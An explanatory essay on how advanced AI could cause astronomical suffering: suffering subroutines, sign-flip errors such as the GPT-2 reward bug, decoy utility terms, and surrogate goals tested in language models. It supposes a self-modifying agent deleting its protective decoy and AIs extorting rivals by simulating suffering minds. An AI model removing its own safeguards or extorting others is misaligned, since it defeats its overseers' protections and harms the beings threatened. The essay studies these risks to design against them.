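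Suppose a superintelligence builds millions of robots and smaller programs to carry out its plans. Animals seem to have evolved pain because it guides their behaviour, and it may be the simplest way to do that, so the AI might build workers that feel pain. Sotala and Gloor call such workers *suffering subroutines*. The workers might also have few pleasures. According to one psychological theory, a negative emotion like fear prompts a specific response like escape, while joy prompts open-ended play that builds skills and friendships. An AI that wanted obedient workers would have more use for fear than for joy. How many workers would suffer depends partly on how simple a mind can be and still suffer, which nobody knows.

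An AI might also simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, study how they behave and then delete them. Or it might rerun the evolution of life on Earth, including all the suffering of wild animals, to estimate how likely it is to meet other civilisations. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of minds inside a computation *mind crime*.

An AI whose moral circle contained only humans, or nobody, would have no reason of its own to avoid any of this. Including the victims in that circle helps but may not be enough. Suppose an AI maximizes total happiness minus total suffering and accepts Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses $10^{14}$ potential lives. Spending an hour designing painless robots would then lose $3.6 \times 10^{17}$ potential lives. The AI would launch robots that suffer rather than wait, unless their suffering outweighed the value of those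 lives.

Leaving the decision to people is also risky. Sotala and Gloor imagine designers who tell an AI to give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. If one person in a million used theirs to torture simulated minds, a population of eight billion would include 8,000 torturers.

In *flawed realisation*, the AI's goal mostly matches human values but has a flaw that drastically changes the result. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "improper" dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. An AI that learned human values but gave attitudes like this too much weight could preserve a great deal of pain for the sake of propriety. Forcing pleasure on people who refuse it would be a similar flaw.

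### Aligned with values that neglect suffering

An AI could cause astronomical suffering without a flaw in its design if the values it learns already neglect some suffering. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, released in July 2026, warns that aligning AI with present values could lock in "our present moral blind spots". Its scenarios include an AI that works as its designers intended but expands factory farming, spreads wild animal suffering, or replicates human lives, including some with severe, chronic suffering. The agent that added up the villagers' preferences and drained the pond at the expense of 10,000 fish also worked as intended.

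The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours argues in *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* that past societies were blind to their own atrocities, and that it would be suspicious if atrocities had ended thirty years ago. Moral errors do more damage as the people who make them gain power. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* gives the example of meat production, which killed at least 10 billion land animals a year from 1970 and about 70 billion by 2020. It adds that descendants who valued untouched nature might seed other planets with wildlife, repeating the predation and disease of Earth's history on each one.

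There is also evidence for optimism. The guide notes that people have come to care about more kinds of beings over time, and that meat grown from cells may replace farms. Sotala and Gloor cite an argument that people are "not evil, just lazy" and will give up cruel practices once something more efficient is available. That argument is reassuring about farms, but with suffering subroutines, pain might be the efficient option. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* is therefore more convincing as a warning against fixing an AI's values early than as a forecast.

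### Near misses

Brian Tomasik argues on his website, Reducing Suffering, that an AI almost aligned with human values could cause far more suffering than one with unrelated goals. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might kill everyone, but it wouldn't value minds for their own sake. One whose values were slightly different from ours might fill the universe with creatures people would sympathise with, and give them terrible lives.

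In his extreme case, SignFlip, an AI has a perfect representation of humanity's utility function $V$, and people tell it to maximise it. A cosmic ray flips a sign in the AI's memory, and it maximises $-V$ instead. In the clinic, Anna is at 50 and Boris at 20 without treatment. An agent that cared only about tidy paperwork might leave them there, but a flipped agent would look for ways to push both to 0. The better the designers had specified $V$, the worse the result would be. If campaigners had persuaded humanity to care about insects, the flipped AI would torment insects too.

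Error-correcting memory could deal with cosmic rays. Tomasik is slightly more worried about human sign errors, although independent teams could each write the utility function and compare their versions. In his real-life example, a staff member on Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign meant to call a hackers' email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". Gibberish would have done no harm, but his reply led a colleague to give the hackers access to the campaign chairman's account.

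In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong. The minds it builds suffer from conditions such as depression or schizophrenia. With the same resources, the AI would cause much less suffering than in SignFlip, because it isn't trying to cause any. However, the mistake in MisconfiguredMinds seems more realistic.

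Concern for animals could make MisconfiguredMinds worse. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so an AI might be able to simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed to simulate one human. For someone who weights a cow at a tenth of a human, those cows could contain 2.8 times as much suffering as the human.

### When concern for suffering does net harm

Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain a fraction $d = 10^{-6}$ of the suffering it would be possible to create. At best, an AI that cares about suffering removes all of it. But with probability $p$, a sign flip makes the AI create as much as possible, which counts as 1. Expected suffering is $d$ without this concern, and with it

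$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

Concern for suffering therefore does net harm once the chance of a sign flip exceeds one in a million.

The threshold is so low because suffering is already rare compared with its possible maximum, so an AI could increase it far more than reduce it. Happiness is rare too, so an AI could also increase it greatly. Suppose a universe with as much happiness as possible counts as +1, one with as much suffering as possible counts as −1, and the default future is close to 0. An AI built to maximise $V$ then has an expected value of $(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p$, which is positive as long as $p$, the chance of a flip, is below one half. Someone who cares only about suffering would therefore accept a much lower risk of a flip than someone who cares equally about happiness and suffering.

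The calculation also assumes that a working AI removes all the default suffering and that a flipped one reaches the maximum. If the working AI removes only a fraction $e$, and the flipped one reaches only a fraction $f$ of the maximum, concern does net harm when approximately

$$p > \frac{e\,d}{f}$$

| Default suffering, $d$ | Fraction removed, $e$ | Fraction of maximum after a flip, $f$ | Concern does net harm above |
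|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 1 | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 1 | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 1 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and Tomasik offers $10^{-6}$ only as an illustration. The probability $p$ is smaller than the chance of a sign error, because the error must also survive every check and take effect in an AI that nobody can stop.

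Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and is undecided about whether concern for suffering is harmful overall. He suspects that such concern does a lot of good among people who might research these questions, but he is less sure about writing it into an AI. He also doubts that near misses are clearly worse than other failures. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand human values well enough to avoid the worst agonies, while a paperclip maximiser would simulate them if that were useful.

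He describes the risk of a near miss as a hump-shaped curve. The risk is roughly zero if nobody does alignment research, zero if the research succeeds perfectly, and highest somewhere in between. More research could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on which side of the peak we are on. Sotala and Gloor recommend general alignment work as a way to reduce s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk is less convinced, partly because of near misses and partly because malevolent people could misuse an AI that obeyed them.

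### A sign error at OpenAI

OpenAI researchers accidentally made a sign error in 2019 while training the language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a score, $r$, fitted to labellers' choices. A model trained on the score alone produced strings of repeated cheerful words. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model's English, so that training raised

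$$r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

where KL measures the drift and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. In effect, training raised $-r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, which pushed the model towards the lowest scores while keeping its English natural. Labellers had been told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening passage was.

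The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggest that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any factory worker stop the production line, could have let a labeller stop the training.

This was SignFlip on a small scale. The model remained fluent, and the labellers' scores for the worst kind of text gave it a target. The case also suggests that many sign errors would just break a system, since this one was dangerous only because the bug affected both terms. It is less informative about the probability in Tomasik's calculation, because the researchers caught the error after training and GPT-2 could not stop them from fixing it.

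### Staying away from fates worse than death

Sotala and Gloor recommend a principle that Yudkowsky proposed, called separation from hyperexistential risk. A hyperexistential risk is the risk of an outcome worse than everyone's quick death. The principle is to choose designs that no small error could cause to produce such an outcome. An AI that maximises an explicit $V$ violates it, because a single sign error would make the AI maximise $-V$.

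Any AI powerful enough to save the world could probably destroy it if its safeguards failed, so designers can't keep such an AI far from every catastrophe. But few goals involve suffering for its own sake, so designers may be able to keep the AI's goals far from those that do.

One apparent fix is to add a decoy to the utility function, so that the worst possible thing is something meaningless, such as a sheet of paper with a particular string of characters on it. If each unit of resources turned into torture scores −1 and each unit turned into these sheets scores −2, a sign flip changes the scores to +1 and +2. The AI would then fill the galaxies with paper, which would be no worse than filling them with paperclips.

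Unfortunately, an agent that could rewrite itself would delete the decoy. It would realise that nobody has any reason to make these sheets except that its own utility function includes them. Suppose it controls $10^{11}$ units of resources and thinks its successor has a one-in-a-million chance of a sign flip. If the successor keeps the decoy, the expected loss is $10^{-6} \times 2 \times 10^{11} = 200{,}000$ points. If the agent deletes the decoy, a flipped successor will use the resources for torture, and the expected loss is only 100,000. By the agent's present values, the sheets are worse than torture, so it removes the protection.

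A repaired version of the decoy uses an event that people don't care about but that would happen occasionally anyway, perhaps a certain pattern of pebbles on a beach. The agent then has a continuing reason to keep the decoy, because a successor without it would let the pebble patterns form. The decoy's weight must be small enough that the agent doesn't neglect its moral patients to prevent these patterns.

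In this example, one natural pattern, which scores −2, wouldn't be enough to make the agent keep the decoy. The agent gains 100,000 points by deleting the decoy, so it would keep it only if more than 50,000 patterns would otherwise form. But the more often the event happens, the more work the agent has to do to prevent it.

Yudkowsky's deeper solution is to give an early AI no complete description of human values, and especially no description of what people consider worse than death. The AI would carry out particular tasks and avoid any other effects its operators had not approved. Sotala and Gloor quote him as saying that if the sign of its utility function is flipped, the AI "just doesn't contain the information needed" to work out which outcomes are worse than death.

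The people who train such an AI could give death and everything worse the same label. Suppose the clinic's agent learns to score a healthy patient at +1, an ill one at 0, and "dead or worse" at −1. If an error flipped the sign of these scores, the agent would score a patient's painless death as highly as agony, so it would have no reason to prefer agony. If the labels had put death at −1 and agony at −100, the flipped agent would aim for agony.

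The principle counts against using an early AI to learn everything people value, as coherent extrapolated volition requires, because the AI would also learn what they would hate most. Merging the labels may not completely remove the danger, because the AI's world model could still contain plenty of information about pain, and some other error might connect that information to its goal.

### Objectives with a harmless minimum

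Designers could also choose an objective whose lowest possible value is the absence of anything good. Tomasik's example is "positive utilitarianism", the view that only happiness matters. If a sign error reversed this goal, the AI would try to eliminate happiness, perhaps by killing everyone, but it would then gain nothing by torturing anyone.

| What the AI maximises | If the sign flips | If its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong |
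|---|---|---|
| Happiness minus suffering | It creates as much suffering as possible | It may create vast numbers of troubled minds |
| The absence of suffering | It creates as much suffering as possible | It has no reason to create minds, so this problem hardly arises |
| Happiness only | It eliminates happiness, with no reason to cause suffering | It may create vast numbers of troubled minds |

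The safest of these objectives depends on the error. A designer who fears a programming mistake would choose happiness only, while one who fears a misunderstanding about minds would choose the absence of suffering.

### Threats against those the agent cares about

An AI can have exactly the right values and still cause suffering, because others can exploit its concern. Suppose a rival agent demands 60 units of medicine from the clinic and threatens to hurt ten villagers, lowering each one's welfare by 30. Let $q$ be the probability that the rival will do it if the clinic's agent refuses, and let $w$ be the weight the agent gives each villager. If each unit of medicine is worth one point to the agent, it pays when

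$$300\,q\,w > 60$$

With a weight of 1, the agent pays if it thinks the threat is more than 20% likely to be real. With a weight of 5, that threshold falls to 4%. With a weight of 0, the agent never pays, so the rival has no reason to threaten the villagers.

A threatener with enough computing power could also create its own victims. Sotala and Gloor include this among the routes to mind crime, since an AI could simulate large numbers of suffering minds to extort an opponent who cares about suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that AIs might do this even if none of them wanted anyone to suffer, because rational agents can fail to reach a compromise, as countries do before a war.

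This danger affects another safeguard that Sotala and Gloor discuss, the fallback goal. A fallback goal is a simpler, less ambitious goal that takes over if the AI's main goal fails certain safety checks. If the fallback goal were to reduce suffering, rival AIs would have a reason to create suffering to control the AI. The designers would also have to ensure the fallback took over at the right time.

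### Deflecting threats with surrogate goals

Tobias Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, suggests giving an agent an extra, "meaningless" goal in the hope that threats will target it instead. For example, the clinic's agent could care as much about the rival burning $100 of its own money as about the rival spending $100 to hurt villagers. The rival could then threaten to burn the money and be just as likely to get the medicine. If the agent refused and the rival carried out its threat, nobody would get hurt.

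The agent has to care equally about both threats, and the rival has to believe that it does. If burning money bothered the agent less, the rival would go on threatening the villagers. If it bothered the agent more, the rival would gain a better way to extort medicine. Even when the two are equal, the rival has no reason to prefer threatening to burn money. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* that designers could make the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against people. But a rival that ignored the surrogate goal would then face a more stubborn agent and might hurt more villagers.

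An agent could instead commit never to give in to any threat, but this would leave the rival worse off. A surrogate goal doesn't change the rival's bargaining position. It also spares the designers from estimating how strong that position is, which they would have to do if they wanted to pay the rival to leave the clinic alone.

In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann identifies private information as a major obstacle. His *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models a threatener that knows better than its target how much it would lose by carrying out each threat. An anonymous rival might lose only the $100 it spent on hurting villagers, while a rival with customers might also lose $50 of business. If the agent can't tell which rival it faces, it can't make burning money equally attractive to both.

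Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours about him or to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumours would have cost it. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times to estimate how often a model gave in, then compared its responses to the money-burning threat with its original responses to the ordinary threat.

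Explaining surrogate goals in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked best, and a three-step method came a close second:

1. The model decides whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money.
2. If it does, the model rewrites it as the ordinary threat.
3. In a fresh conversation, the model responds to the rewritten version.

The fresh conversation matters because a model that knew the threat was harmless might be less willing to give in.

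A surrogate goal should also have no effect when nobody is making a threat. For example, the clinic's agent shouldn't spend its budget campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. The researchers tested this with 1,216 other scenarios in which money might burn. The three-step method changed the models' choices by at most 1–5%, depending on the model, while fine-tuning changed them by about 9%.

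These results show that language models can imitate the required behaviour in simple cases. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old, and GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many of the threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results. The models could only give in or refuse, and every threat had an obvious counterpart. Real threats may involve third parties or allow many possible responses, which makes an equivalent response harder to define. The experiment also did not test whether real threateners would switch to the surrogate, which is what would protect the villagers.

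### The price of leaving suffering out

An agent that cannot represent terrible outcomes may do nothing to prevent them. Suppose welfare runs from −100 to 100, and designers protect against sign flips by having a clinic's agent count anything below 0 as 0. Boris, a patient, is at −80. A painkiller would raise him to −20, but the agent counts both levels as 0. An experimental drug has a 10% chance of raising him to 10 and a 90% chance of lowering him to −100. The agent values the drug at $0.1 \times 10 = 1$ and the painkiller at 0, so it chooses the drug. Boris's actual expected welfare is −89 with the drug and −20 with the painkiller.

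The same ignorance could be disastrous in an AI that ran a civilisation, because an AI indifferent to suffering might run cruel simulations or build workers that suffer. Sotala and Gloor also hope that a well-aligned superintelligence would stop others from causing suffering on a vast scale, which an AI that couldn't recognise suffering couldn't do. In terms of Tomasik's calculation, leaving suffering out avoids an expected harm of about $pf$ but gives up a benefit of $ed$. If the AI's own workers would account for much of the default suffering, $d$ could be far larger than $10^{-6}$, and leaving suffering out would probably be a mistake.

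The case for leaving it out is much stronger when the AI has a limited task and people can see most of what it does. The AI could report anything in its broad category of bad outcomes and let people decide which ones are worst. The clinic's agent could tell Ruth that Boris is doing badly and let her choose the painkiller, without having to rank agony below death. But this safeguard fails once the agent acts faster than people can check its work. It also does little for fish, simulated minds or Clara, whose suffering Ruth can't see either.
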